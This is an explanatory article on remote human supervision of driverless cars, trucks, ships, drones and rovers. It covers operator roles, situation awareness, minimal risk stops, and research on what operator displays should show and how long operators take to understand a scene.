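# Human supervision of autonomous systems from a distance: what remote operators need to know and how they decide

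## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system from a distance?

Remote supervision of an autonomous system means overseeing a machine from somewhere else while it mostly controls its own movement. People do this for driverless taxis and trucks, some ships, many drones and the rovers on Mars. A remote operator monitors, advises or controls the machine, usually from a desk with several screens. Because the operator can't go and look at the scene around the machine, they have to judge it from camera pictures, sensor data and other people's reports.

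Companies differ on what the job consists of. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles what their remote operators do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied for the truck company Aurora that its remote operators advise a truck much as a dispatcher advises a human trucker. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff follow no particular car and wait for questions.

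### One taxi and one question

A Waymo taxi can carry a passenger across a city with nobody at the wheel and no remote operator watching. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, steers, brakes and tracks the traffic.

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a driverless taxi comes to a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern that might close a lane or only shift it. The automated driving system (ADS) can send a question about which lane the cones close to a remote operator who is free and certified for that type of request. The operator sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected around it, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about before answering.

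The ADS stays in charge while it waits for a remote operator's answer. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, told Markey that an answer takes seconds on average, including transmission and the operator's thinking time. The ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before an answer arrives. If an answer arrives in time, the ADS checks it against current conditions before using or rejecting it. In one Waymo video, the operator suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the operator proposed a way back into traffic, and the car followed it. After helping one car, the operator returns to a common pool, and the next question may come from a different car.

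Some answers affect what the car does more than the one about the cones. A remote operator can tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it. In Waymo's example, the operator guides the car into a private driveway, which it would normally avoid, to let a truck pass on a blocked, narrow street. If none of this works, the company sends someone to fetch the car.

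### Monitoring, assistance and driving

The taxi is an example of remote assistance, in which a person gives a machine information or advice while it keeps control of its own movement. In remote monitoring, a person watches a machine's state from elsewhere without advising or steering it. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle from another place.

*Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) describes a Swedish simulator study that combined monitoring, assistance and remote driving in one session. Fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania were put in charge of ten simulated trucks running between two hubs. For much of the session, they monitored the trucks' positions and delays on a screen. When a bathtub blocked part of the road, a truck requested permission to cross the side line and go round it. The participant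 assisted by giving permission, and the truck did the driving. When the sensors could not confirm that the road beneath a large puddle was safe, the participant moved to a second desk with a steering wheel and pedals and drove the truck through. Monitoring also involved some intervention, because participants had to keep the trucks evenly spaced by delaying some of them at the hubs.

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's driving software, rather than by the equipment on the operator's desk. It divides that software into three stages. "Sense" turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move. "Plan" picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. "Act" turns the plan into steering, throttle and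 brake. An operator is assisting if their input enters at Sense or Plan, and driving if it enters at Act. For example, an answer to the cone question would enter at Sense, and a drawn path would enter at Plan.

In one example, a car stops because its software cannot determine whether a dark patch ahead is an obstacle or a shadow. The remote operator uses a steering wheel to "drive" straight over the patch on a screen. If the software uses this input only as confirmation that the patch is harmless, and then drives the car itself, the operator has assisted the car rather than driven it, despite using a steering wheel.

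Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate mode. They argue that a person can monitor well only with a purpose in mind, and that the purpose comes from assisting or driving. That seems right as a matter of psychology, but "monitoring" is still a useful word for the long stretches in which an operator only watches.

While monitoring, the operator decides only whether something needs attention. While driving, the operator decides nearly everything, though automatic emergency braking may still intervene. While assisting, the operator judges what the scene means or which way to go, and the ADS decides whether and how to move. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles make this final decision, although Tesla also lets its operators drive a stuck car slowly as a last resort.

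The ADS's final say over a remote operator's advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds when that advice contradicts its sensors. If the ADS has detected an object but accepts the operator's reply that the way is clear, it disregards its own detection and may enter conditions its designers never meant it to handle. Shi and colleagues point out that it can then no longer avoid collisions reliably, and they conclude that the operator must keep watching. In McNamara's account, however, Waymo's operators return to the pool once the car proceeds. Waymo would presumably reply that its ADS refuses any path it finds unsafe. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), doubts such assurances because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus after a remote operator gave it wrong information.

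Koopman goes further in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that a single added input is enough to make someone a driver. On this view, a Waymo car that requests help could count for some tens of seconds as a "Level 2" car, meaning one that a human driver still has to supervise. By Shi and colleagues' test, Koopman is wrong because the operator's answer never reaches the Act stage. But that test traces where information goes, so one can accept its result and still share Koopman's concern about who is responsible for the outcome.

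### Supervisory control and situation awareness

The older and more general name for this kind of work is supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, watching it carry them out and intervening when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the idea from the 1960s on, at first with William Ferrell. They considered how a person on Earth could control a robot arm on the Moon. The operator sees each movement only seconds after commanding it, and so has to move the arm a little, wait, look, and move it again. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed sending the arm a goal and having a computer on the Moon make the small corrections. *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, credits Sheridan's later work with the principle behind remote assistance, in which a person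 approves a manoeuvre and the machine carries it out.

In Sheridan's account of supervisory control, the supervisor watches the process. Waymo's remote operators do an unusual, partial version of this job because they mostly don't watch. They intervene when asked, and have to work out what is happening without having followed the events that led up to it.

Researchers call the thing they need situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the American engineer whose definition most of the field uses, divides it into three levels. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review of research on remotely operated ships, applies the same levels at sea. On the road they look like this:

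- Perception, the first level, is noticing what is there. The operator sees a row of cones, a parked truck and a cyclist.
- Comprehension, the second, is understanding what it means. The cones close the right lane, and the truck belongs to the road crew and will not be leaving soon.
- Projection, the third, is anticipating what happens next. The cyclist will have to swing left around the cones, into the gap that the taxi would use.

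An operator can have the first level without the others. Someone who sees every cone but doesn't anticipate the cyclist's next move may well approve a path that will be blocked two seconds later. The Scania participants also felt a lack of projection, and asked Andersson and colleagues for forecasting tools that would show how changing one truck would affect the rest of the fleet before they made the change.

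### The minimal risk condition

A vehicle that cannot continue and has no usable answer yet needs a safe default. This default is the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that the vehicle reaches by itself. The vehicle stops in a parking space or on the hard shoulder at best, and in its current lane at worst.

Companies rely heavily on their vehicles' ability to stop safely without human help. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the freeway if no remote operator responds, and Motional's cars are supposed to make a controlled stop if the connection drops. German law requires driverless vehicles to reach a minimal risk condition after a technical fault, at the edge of their permitted area, and whenever they could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a solid line to get around an obstacle. The remote operator, whom German law calls the technical supervisor,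 can then approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed or suggest another, but the vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger somebody. According to BASt, the automated driving system makes the final decision to move off again under remote assistance, while the remote driver makes it under remote driving.

"Minimal" risk means the least risk available, which can still be considerable. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) noted in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that people in the industry disagreed about whether stopping in a line of traffic is a sensible policy. Other drivers may hit the car or swerve around it, and the passenger is stuck inside. Waymo has built a tool for the most dangerous case, a car stopped on a fast road in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to move out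 of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Many cars stopping at once create a different problem, because together they can block traffic even if each may be following a reasonable rule. Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, describes how driverless cars blocked traffic in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025 and again on 4 July 2026. In July, fireworks and congestion delayed the cars until many ran out of battery, which made the congestion worse. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who until then had been friendly to the technology, urged Congress to regulate it and objected to driverless cars stopping in active lanes such as bus lanes.

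### Ships, drones and rovers

How well findings about road vehicles apply to other autonomous systems depends on the communication delay between operator and machine, the number of machines each person supervises, and the time available for a decision.

A Mars rover is the extreme case for delay. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach it, so nobody can drive it in real time, and a whole team plans a day or more of work for one machine. The team has hours to think, and a rover that stops and waits usually comes to no harm. A large ship also gives its operator more time than a car does, often minutes, but it needs a long distance to stop or turn, so a late decision is hard to correct. One shore centre may supervise several ships. Staffing varies most among drones. A military drone can occupy a whole crew, while a delivery company wants one person to supervise many aircraft. A drone in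 the air can't pull over and wait as a car can. It has to keep flying or land somewhere, and its battery or fuel limits how long anyone can deliberate.

Remote operators of road vehicles face only a short delay, but they have very little time to act. Designers therefore leave collision avoidance to the ADS, so that no one's life should depend on a remote operator's reflexes. That leaves events that unfold more slowly than a crash but still cannot wait in a queue. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) used a shooting in Austin as an example of the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help.

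### Why people are still there

People remain involved because roads keep producing situations that the software's makers did not foresee, which engineers call edge cases. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a trailer in the shape of a giant dog. The software may classify it as an animal, but animals do not travel at motorway speed, and the mismatch could set off an emergency stop. A human would recognise the trailer at once. They also report that in California's 2019 road tests, Waymo's test cars handed control back to a human 110 times in 1.45 million miles. More than half of those cases (61) involved perception problems, such as failing to detect an object correctly.

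The list of hard cases is getting shorter. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* gives a contractor directing traffic with hand signals as an example of something a driverless car is unlikely to understand. By 2024, Waymo said a crossing guard directing traffic was a common scenario that its cars handled alone. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. This fits what Shi and colleagues report as the prevailing view, that remote operation is a "bridging technology" to fill the gaps until the software improves.

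Motional's numbers are shares, however, and a share can fall sharply while the total stays the same. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen but won't give the figures. Markey's office could not get any of the seven companies to disclose how often their remote operators step in, so no outsider can tell how quickly the need is shrinking. Total requests could also rise while the rate per mile falls if the fleet grows fast enough, and new cities bring unfamiliar situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that still run into situations for which they have no set response.

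Mutzenich and colleagues reject the idea that automation will eventually remove the human, calling it a fundamental misconception. German law supports their position for now, because it requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, however rarely the vehicle needs one. Waymo expects its cars to need less and less help, but it still promises that a human will remain available. This permanent role could be small, and a person may not always fill it. Shi and colleagues mention proposals in which the remote operator is itself an automated system.

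## What does a remote operator need to know from the field?

A driver who comes to a blocked road has already felt the car slow down, heard a horn, noticed a cyclist at the edge of vision and watched the traffic ahead for the last half-minute. A remote operator who joins at that moment knows only what the vehicle's sensors pick up and the screen displays.

### What distance takes away

Remote operators feel almost none of the vehicle's motion, so a kerb, a pothole or a skid appears only as a jolt in the picture, if at all. They also hear nothing from the vehicle unless it has microphones and the company sends the audio on. Nothing in common use replaces smell. Someone standing beside the car would smell leaking fuel or hot brakes, but a camera shows nothing until there is a puddle or smoke.

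A remote operator can still see the car's surroundings, but less well than a driver in the car. *Far Out* (Graf, 2024), a Munich dissertation on displays for remote operators, lists a narrow field of view, awkward camera positions, trouble staying oriented and weak depth perception among the main problems. On a flat picture, it can be hard to tell whether a gap is wide enough for the car. A driver in the car who can't see past a parked van can lean forward, or get out and look. An operator with fixed cameras can change the viewpoint only by moving the car, but may need a better view to decide whether to move it.

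Mariners use the term "ship sense" for the feel of a vessel under way, including how it rolls, how quickly the bow responds to the rudder, and how the hull shudders when it hits a wave badly. An officer on the bridge may slow down because the motion feels wrong, before any instrument reading crosses a limit. An operator in a shore control centre can't feel that motion and sees a roll only as a number or a tilting line on a display. Van de Merwe et al. point out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that plans for remote supervision assume operators can perceive and understand the ship's situation from the information they receive. Sensors can measure vibration and acceleration, which could restore some of ship sense to operators on shore. But somebody has to decide in advance which measurements matter, and a person on board can notice something that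 nobody thought to measure.

A remote operator also starts without knowing what the car was doing before the handover or why it needs help. Graf notes that a driver inside the car knows both when taking control.

### What the screen has to supply

To make up for these losses, the operator needs information about the scene itself, the machine's state, what it has detected, its planned actions, why it requested help, what happened just before, and how old the data are. Some of these items sound similar but are distinct.

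A remote operator needs to see both the camera video and the software's detections, and to be able to tell them apart. If a child appears on the video with no outline around her, the software may have missed her. An outline around a patch of shadow suggests that the software has detected an object that isn't there. A display that shows only the software's drawing of the street hides the errors the operator is there to catch, because there is no video to compare it with.

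The machine's state includes who is in control of it. If the operator believes the ADS is steering while the ADS is waiting for the operator to steer, nobody is steering. Intentions matter because an operator can't judge a plan without seeing what it would lead to. In slides on ship displays, van de Merwe (2023) separates four layers: the objects the system has detected, its assessment of the risk, the actions it plans and how it is carrying them out. A supervisor can then see at which layer something has gone wrong. A ship that turns the wrong way because it didn't detect a fishing boat needs a different response from one that detected the boat but planned badly.

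Operators often need to know an object's recent history to interpret what they see. A van that has stood in the lane for ten minutes is an obstacle, but one that pulled up five seconds ago may be about to leave. Operators also need to know how old the data is, because a delayed picture looks exactly like a live one, and a frozen picture can look like a quiet street. With a half-second delay, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h is nearly three metres ahead of where they appear on screen.

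### How researchers drew up the lists

In 2020, Graf and Heinrich Hussmann published a list of what remote operators of road vehicles need to know. They interviewed 18 IT professionals from the car industry in a driving simulator. The participants described what they expected to see before the screen came on, drove a simulated vehicle using three overlapping camera images covering 180 degrees, and then discussed the experience. After removing duplicates, Graf and Hussmann had 80 needs in 12 categories, including the vehicle's position and faults, the weather, the terrain and the state of the connection.

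In a follow-up study, ten people sorted the 80 statements online. They imagined an automated vehicle stuck behind an obstacle at a four-way junction, with cars and pedestrians around it. Each participant picked out the information needed to drive on safely, assigned it to a main or a second screen, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Their choices came down to 20 entries, some of them whole categories. A selection shows how opinion divided:

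| Information | Gave it 5 out of 5 | Put it on the main screen |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and obstacles | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All-round view | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Status of other sensors | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Vehicle speed | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Vehicle issues (past, present and expected) | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted vehicle position, allowing for delay | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| State of the connection | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
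| Task objectives | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Graf's chapter presents this as an analysis by subject matter experts, but no participant in either study had remotely controlled an automated vehicle. Six of the nine people who rated the state of the connection gave it only a 1 or a 2, even though the job depends on it, probably because they had never lost the picture halfway through a manoeuvre. The 80 statements also include nothing about sound. Later researchers have described the 20 entries as "critical for safe teleoperation", but ten people sorting cards about one junction is weak evidence for that claim.

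That description comes from Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*. They then interviewed nine people with more experience. Each had worked in remote operation for at least a year, and seven had operated a remote-controlled vehicle, but they were engineers, product managers, researchers and company heads rather than people who answer vehicles' requests all day.

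A team at the Technical University of Munich collected 57 kinds of information from more than 60 existing displays. Experts then marked each kind as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary at every stage of a request, from self-driving through the handover to a human and back again. Five experts answered for remote driving and four for remote assistance. For assistance, they nearly always wanted the camera video, the vehicle's speed and an indication of who was in control. They saw no need for engine speed, mileage, oil level or a compass.

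Respondents who answered for remote driving wanted somewhat more information, including the steering angle, the indicators, sound from inside and outside the vehicle, and its predicted path. Maps and route information scored higher for remote assistance. This makes sense, because someone assisting mainly judges where the vehicle should go, while someone driving also has to control it all the way there. The average gap was small, at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 2. Wolf and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect who was in each group, since people who move passengers have different concerns from people who move freight. Three experts doubted that operators should have to switch microphones on and off, and suggested software that forwards only the relevant conversations.

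Wolf and colleagues then built a display for remote assistance and tested it online with 36 people, mostly men in their twenties with no experience of the work. The participants guided a car along about 50 metres of an American residential street by clicking on photographs. The static version of the display kept every element on screen throughout. The dynamic version showed fewer elements while the car drove itself and brought the rest back when the car needed help.

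Participants took 77 seconds on average with the static display and 16% less time with the dynamic one. They also rated the dynamic display as more usable, giving it 76.6 out of 100 compared with 68.5 for the static one. But everyone used the static display first, then repeated the same scene with the dynamic one, so practice could explain both results. Practice is the more likely explanation for the faster times, because the two displays contained the same elements while participants were guiding the car. A third of participants noticed no difference between the displays. The test had no real vehicle, moving traffic or delay.

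The 36 novices also rated the elements, and they valued details about the vehicle more than the experts did. The experts put more weight on delay, network quality, communication and who was in control. Like the novices, Graf's participants had neglected the connection. People ask for information they can imagine lacking, and someone who has only clicked through photographs can't easily imagine the picture being out of date. The experts' ratings are limited too, because the 57 items came from existing displays and so were unlikely to include anything designers had not already thought of. A high rating in either study doesn't show that the information leads to better decisions.

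For the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Koen van de Merwe started by watching and interviewing 11 ship navigators to find out what they need to know when they apply the rules for avoiding collisions. Van de Merwe then developed displays in workshops with five navigators and tested the displays on 34. Watching people work reveals needs that they would not think to mention. But these navigators were doing the conventional job, so they would not have had to ask for information that they get just by being on the bridge.

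### Does a display built from the list help?

Graf built two screens from the chosen entries and tested them with 18 people, who again had no experience of automated vehicles. The participants watched recorded street scenes in which a vehicle had stopped for an obstacle or a closed road. They took as long as they liked, pressed a button to take over, and then answered questions about the scene.

Participants answered 51% of the questions correctly with the new display, against 31% without it. They took about twice as long to press the button, 35 seconds against 17, but did not rate the work as more demanding. Those who looked longer tended to know more, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time rather than the display. Participants liked the highlighted obstacle, the predicted paths of other road users and the laser-scanner picture, but found the map too prominent. They asked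 for more information about what the vehicle had been doing before it stopped.

Graf's next prototype showed much less, adding a warning sign to the video at the spot that had confused the software. Driving software labels every part of a camera picture as road, sky, car and so on. To find labelling mistakes, the prototype used a second program to paint an artificial picture from the labels alone. Where the painted street differs clearly from the real one, the labels are probably wrong. For instance, if the software has mislabelled a group of traffic cones, the painted picture won't show them properly and so won't match the camera picture there.

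Fifteen people watched a simulated car approach a junction where an unidentified construction site blocked its way. After seven seconds, those with the warning sign answered 40% of questions correctly, compared with 10% for those without it. After ten seconds, the scores were 80% and about 38%. These differences are large, but each figure is based on only four or five scores. Graf concludes that the sign also shortens takeovers, but the experiment fixed the viewing times in advance, so it could not show this. Still, people seem to have understood more after ten seconds with a single well-placed sign than after 35 seconds with the fuller display, although the comparison is rough because the scenes and questions differed.

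### The stated reason for stopping

A warning sign marks where the problem is, and a short text message can give the vehicle's diagnosis of it. Operators rely heavily on such messages. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch between three and nine simulated vehicles on a large screen and to call another operator for any that were stuck. Each vehicle had a forward video, a coloured border showing its estimate of the risk, a timer that ran while it stood still, and a message such as "Stopped In Congestion". Participants sent help 92% of the time when the message was a request for help, and held back 94% of the time when it wasn't.

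The vehicle's message nearly determined whether participants intervened. This is efficient if the vehicle has assessed its situation correctly, but it leaves little independent checking if the vehicle is wrong (a later section deals with over-trust). Participants also intervened more often the longer a stop lasted, whether or not the vehicle needed help. More than half of the needless interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out. Those stops averaged 45 seconds, and participants could not see the doors or the cabin. One explained that as the seconds passed without news, a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction. Several wanted a camera inside the vehicle or updates on the passengers' progress.

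The coloured border had an effect that Bogg and Birrell did not expect. It normally turned amber after ten seconds at a standstill, to signal a stop that was probably temporary. They left the amber out for one event in each trial, thinking that participants would then overlook vehicles in trouble. Instead, participants intervened more, both when the vehicle needed it and when it didn't. The amber border had apparently reassured them that the vehicle was aware of its own situation. (The altered event always came last for the vehicle concerned, so its position in the trial may have played some part.)

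Bogg and Birrell recommend showing a confirming message when the vehicle is performing as expected and no message when it is uncertain. Silence would push people towards intervening, and intervening unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to intervene when needed. But an operator who sees no message can't tell whether the vehicle is uncertain or the message system has failed. A message saying that the vehicle is uncertain would remove that ambiguity.

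### Showing the machine's reasoning

Researchers call a display "transparent" if it shows what an automated system is trying to do, how it reached its decision and what it expects to happen next. In many transparency experiments, people choose between unmanned vehicles. In Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), a software adviser was wrong on three of every eight missions. People performed better the more of its reasoning they could see, without becoming slower or reporting a heavier workload.

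*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger test with 131 undergraduates. On each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose between two unmanned vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. These factors were weighted differently from mission to mission, and conditions such as rain could change them. A software adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. A participant who always agreed with it would have scored 75%, so doing better required spotting the bad recommendations.

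In half of the missions, participants saw only how the adviser had weighed the three factors. In the other half, they also saw its calculations, the conditions it had taken into account and their predicted effect on each plan. With the fuller display, they used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. The gain in speed makes sense in this task because the display did arithmetic that participants would otherwise have had to do or check themselves.

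Seeing the reasoning doesn't always help people catch errors, though. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that in earlier experiments of this kind, the extra detail mainly helped participants accept good advice. It helped them less with rejecting bad advice, and in one experiment it made them worse at it. For a remote operator, approving a bad path is a much more serious error than rejecting a good one, because it may put the car in front of a bus rather than delay the passengers by a minute.

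The benefit is also modest enough to vary between studies. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two further studies with the same kind of task, in which more detail made people faster but no more accurate. Pooled with the group's earlier experiments, the results still favoured showing more detail. That is reasonable evidence for this kind of task, but the group tested no other kind. All the relevant facts were on the screen and every mission had a correct answer, and neither is true when an operator has to deal with a blocked road.

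The best evidence from experienced people comes from ships. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 navigators to interpret what a collision-avoidance system was doing in 16 traffic situations. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, and it helped them follow the system's reasoning even in complex traffic. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned. The delay may be acceptable on a ship with several minutes to act, but Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where time is critical, which would include a car stopped on a fast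 road.

### Showing uncertainty

Telling operators how confident the machine is may not help them. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft told about half of their participants whether an automated adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. This made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

When the label showed low confidence, participants rejected more of the bad advice, but they also rejected more of the good advice and took longer to decide. The label changed how willing they were to agree without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a related problem in a 2006 experiment with pilots. Pilots who could see a system's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft were less likely to follow that advice blindly, but many made a habit of rejecting every low-confidence recommendation, including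 the correct ones.

*Automation Transparency* found that displaying uncertainty in a driving simulator helped people match their trust to the system's actual abilities, but also increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. Although the participants were in the car, a remote operator supervising several vehicles also has other tasks.

A confidence label such as "somewhat confident" may help so little because it gives the operator a reason to worry without showing where to look. Graf's warning sign also expresses doubt, but it marks the place in the picture that is in doubt, so the operator can check whether the object is a cone or a child. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of display directly, but "unsure whether this object is solid" seems more useful to display than "70% confident".

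### More information or less clutter?

The strongest evidence against adding detail comes from military aviation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do several computer tasks at once, with automation that could take over part of the work. In some sessions, a display showed the automation's state and reasons. The display raised the aviators' workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. They also understood and anticipated the situation less well with it.

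This result seems to contradict the experiments with ships and unmanned vehicles, but the tasks were different. Tatasciore's students had one decision to make, and the added detail concerned that decision. The aviators were doing several tasks at once, so looking at the automation's reasons took their attention from the other tasks. A remote operator may face both situations in one shift, since answering a single request resembles the students' task and watching nine vehicles is closer to the aviators'. If so, the operator should see a good deal about a vehicle that has asked for help and very little about the others. The dynamic display from Munich works on this principle, although the test of it couldn't show that the principle was right.

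Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons by default and showing them selectively or when the operator asks. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested a similar approach by letting participants choose the level of detail for each mission. Participants asked for the fuller version on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their accuracy did not improve. They were no more likely to ask when more was at stake, which is a concern if operators have to call up important facts themselves. The case for detail on demand therefore rests mainly on keeping the screen clear, and the display should always show anything that could make an answer dangerous.

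Most measures of workload are questionnaires, so they need to be interpreted with care. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy of three vehicles with the help of a route-planning program. Their own ratings of workload fell slightly as they saw more of the program's reasoning, but physiological measurements did not match these ratings. Similarly, Graf's participants reported no extra effort from a display that doubled the time they needed. Operators may not notice when a screen shows too much, so it is safer to measure how long they take and what they miss.

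### One request at a blocked road

Suppose boxes have fallen off a lorry and are blocking a driverless taxi's lane on a two-way street. The taxi can get past only by crossing a solid line, so it stops and requests remote assistance. The studies above suggest the following order for the information on the operator's screen, although nobody has tested it as a complete design.

1. **The question and the time stopped.** One line is enough: "Boxes in lane. Cross solid line to pass? Stopped for 12 seconds." Next to it, the screen confirms that the taxi is stationary and the ADS is in control.
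2. **The live view ahead, with its age.** The delay appears on the picture itself, where the operator is already looking. If the video freezes, the picture changes colour so that nobody mistakes it for an empty street.
3. **What the ADS has detected, and where it is unsure.** Outlines on the video mark the boxes and the road users, and a warning sign marks anything the software can't identify. If the lorry driver is crouching behind the boxes and has no outline, the operator needs to notice that before anything else on this list.
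4. **The view to the sides and behind.** An overhead drawing adds the predicted paths of other road users, including the cyclist who is about to overtake the taxi on the side it wants to use.
5. **The last 20 seconds.** A short replay reveals whether the boxes have just fallen and whether someone has started to clear them. If someone has, waiting may be the best answer.
6. **The path that the ADS proposes.** The line runs all the way to the point where the taxi returns to its own lane. It appears after the scene because an operator who sees a ready-made answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it.
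7. **Further detail on request.** This includes why the ADS ruled out other paths, a map for a possible detour, and sound from the street. A siren or a message from a passenger should come through without a request.
8. **What happens after the answer.** The operator sees whether the ADS has accepted the advice and can follow the taxi until it is back in its lane.

The operator's screen does not show mileage, oil level or engine speed. It shows the battery level only if the charge is low enough to affect the choice between waiting for the lorry driver and taking a long way round.

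## How long does it take to understand a scene one is not in?

A remote operator can respond to a stopped vehicle within seconds but may take much longer to understand what is going on around it. The two times are easy to confuse because a quick response looks the same whether or not the operator has understood the scene.

### Arriving without a memory

Some cars drive themselves for part of a journey and then signal the person in the driver's seat to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of research on this handover, reports an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the driver, the situation and what the driver was doing beforehand.

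A driver in the seat can start to understand the scene before taking over, but a remote operator called to a stopped car has not seen what led up to the stop. In the Delft simulator experiment reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the car drove itself for 30 to 60 seconds before it requested a takeover. Participants could do something else during that time, but they could also glance up at the road.

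The experts whom Wolf and colleagues interviewed said that a remote operator receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle, and only then starts to assess the situation. One expert added that remote operation pays only if operators do other work while they wait, such as monitoring the fleet, so a request will often interrupt that work.

Being far from the vehicle and arriving late to the scene are separate handicaps for a remote operator. Shi and colleagues distinguish reactive remote driving, in which a vehicle calls the operator in, from continuous remote driving, in which the operator drives throughout. A continuous remote driver feels the road no better than a reactive one, but remembers the last few minutes of the drive.

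Even someone sitting in the car can take the wheel before they understand the traffic. The doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) cites a 2017 experiment in which Lu and colleagues showed people clips of a three-lane road. Viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the positions of the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds.

The review also describes field trials from 2004, in which remote operators helped semi-autonomous vehicles across several kinds of terrain. Operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it could give no cause. The missing message probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a problem that a vehicle can't diagnose is likely to be harder for a person too. Still, British guidance from 2020 looks very demanding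 next to these figures, because it expected a remote operator to match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car.

### Measuring what somebody has understood

The best-known way to measure how well someone understands a scene is to stop it and ask questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley designed for pilots, researchers freeze a simulation, ask the participant what is there, what it means and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the simulation. The score is objective, but it depends on memory, so it misses anything the person noticed, used and forgot. Some researchers have also asked about things that didn't matter for the job, as Endsley found in a review of 243 papers.

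Good questions are hard to write. Mutzenich tested a set on 12 people and had to change many of them. One asked why the sun might be a hazard, which anyone could answer without watching the video. Another asked what was unusual about a bus stop. The expected answer was that a car had parked in it, but some people answered that it was a wooden hut, which is also unusual in Britain.

Asking people to predict what happens next tests something closer to what an operator needs, but a scene could reasonably continue in several ways. Mutzenich rewrote a question about whether the driver was likely to accelerate because neither yes nor no was clearly wrong. Someone who expects a pedestrian to step out hasn't necessarily misread the scene if the pedestrian stays on the kerb.

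Self-ratings are quick, and the Delft researchers collected them after every takeover, but people can't report what they failed to notice. Mutzenich cites a 2011 study in which overconfident fighter pilots survived fewer simulated missions.

Eye tracking does not require interrupting people or asking them to remember what they saw. It records where they look, but not whether they take in what is there, and it misses anything they notice in their peripheral vision.

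### What people notice in a video

In Mutzenich's first experiment, published in 2021 as *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, ten people watched eight clips of British roads, filmed from a moving car, and answered only two open questions aloud, about what was happening and what would happen next. Different people noticed different things in the same clip, and each person noticed the same kinds of things from clip to clip. Some always mentioned the makes and colours of cars, while others mentioned only where the cars were. One participant said 90% less than another, so spoken reports partly measure how talkative people are.

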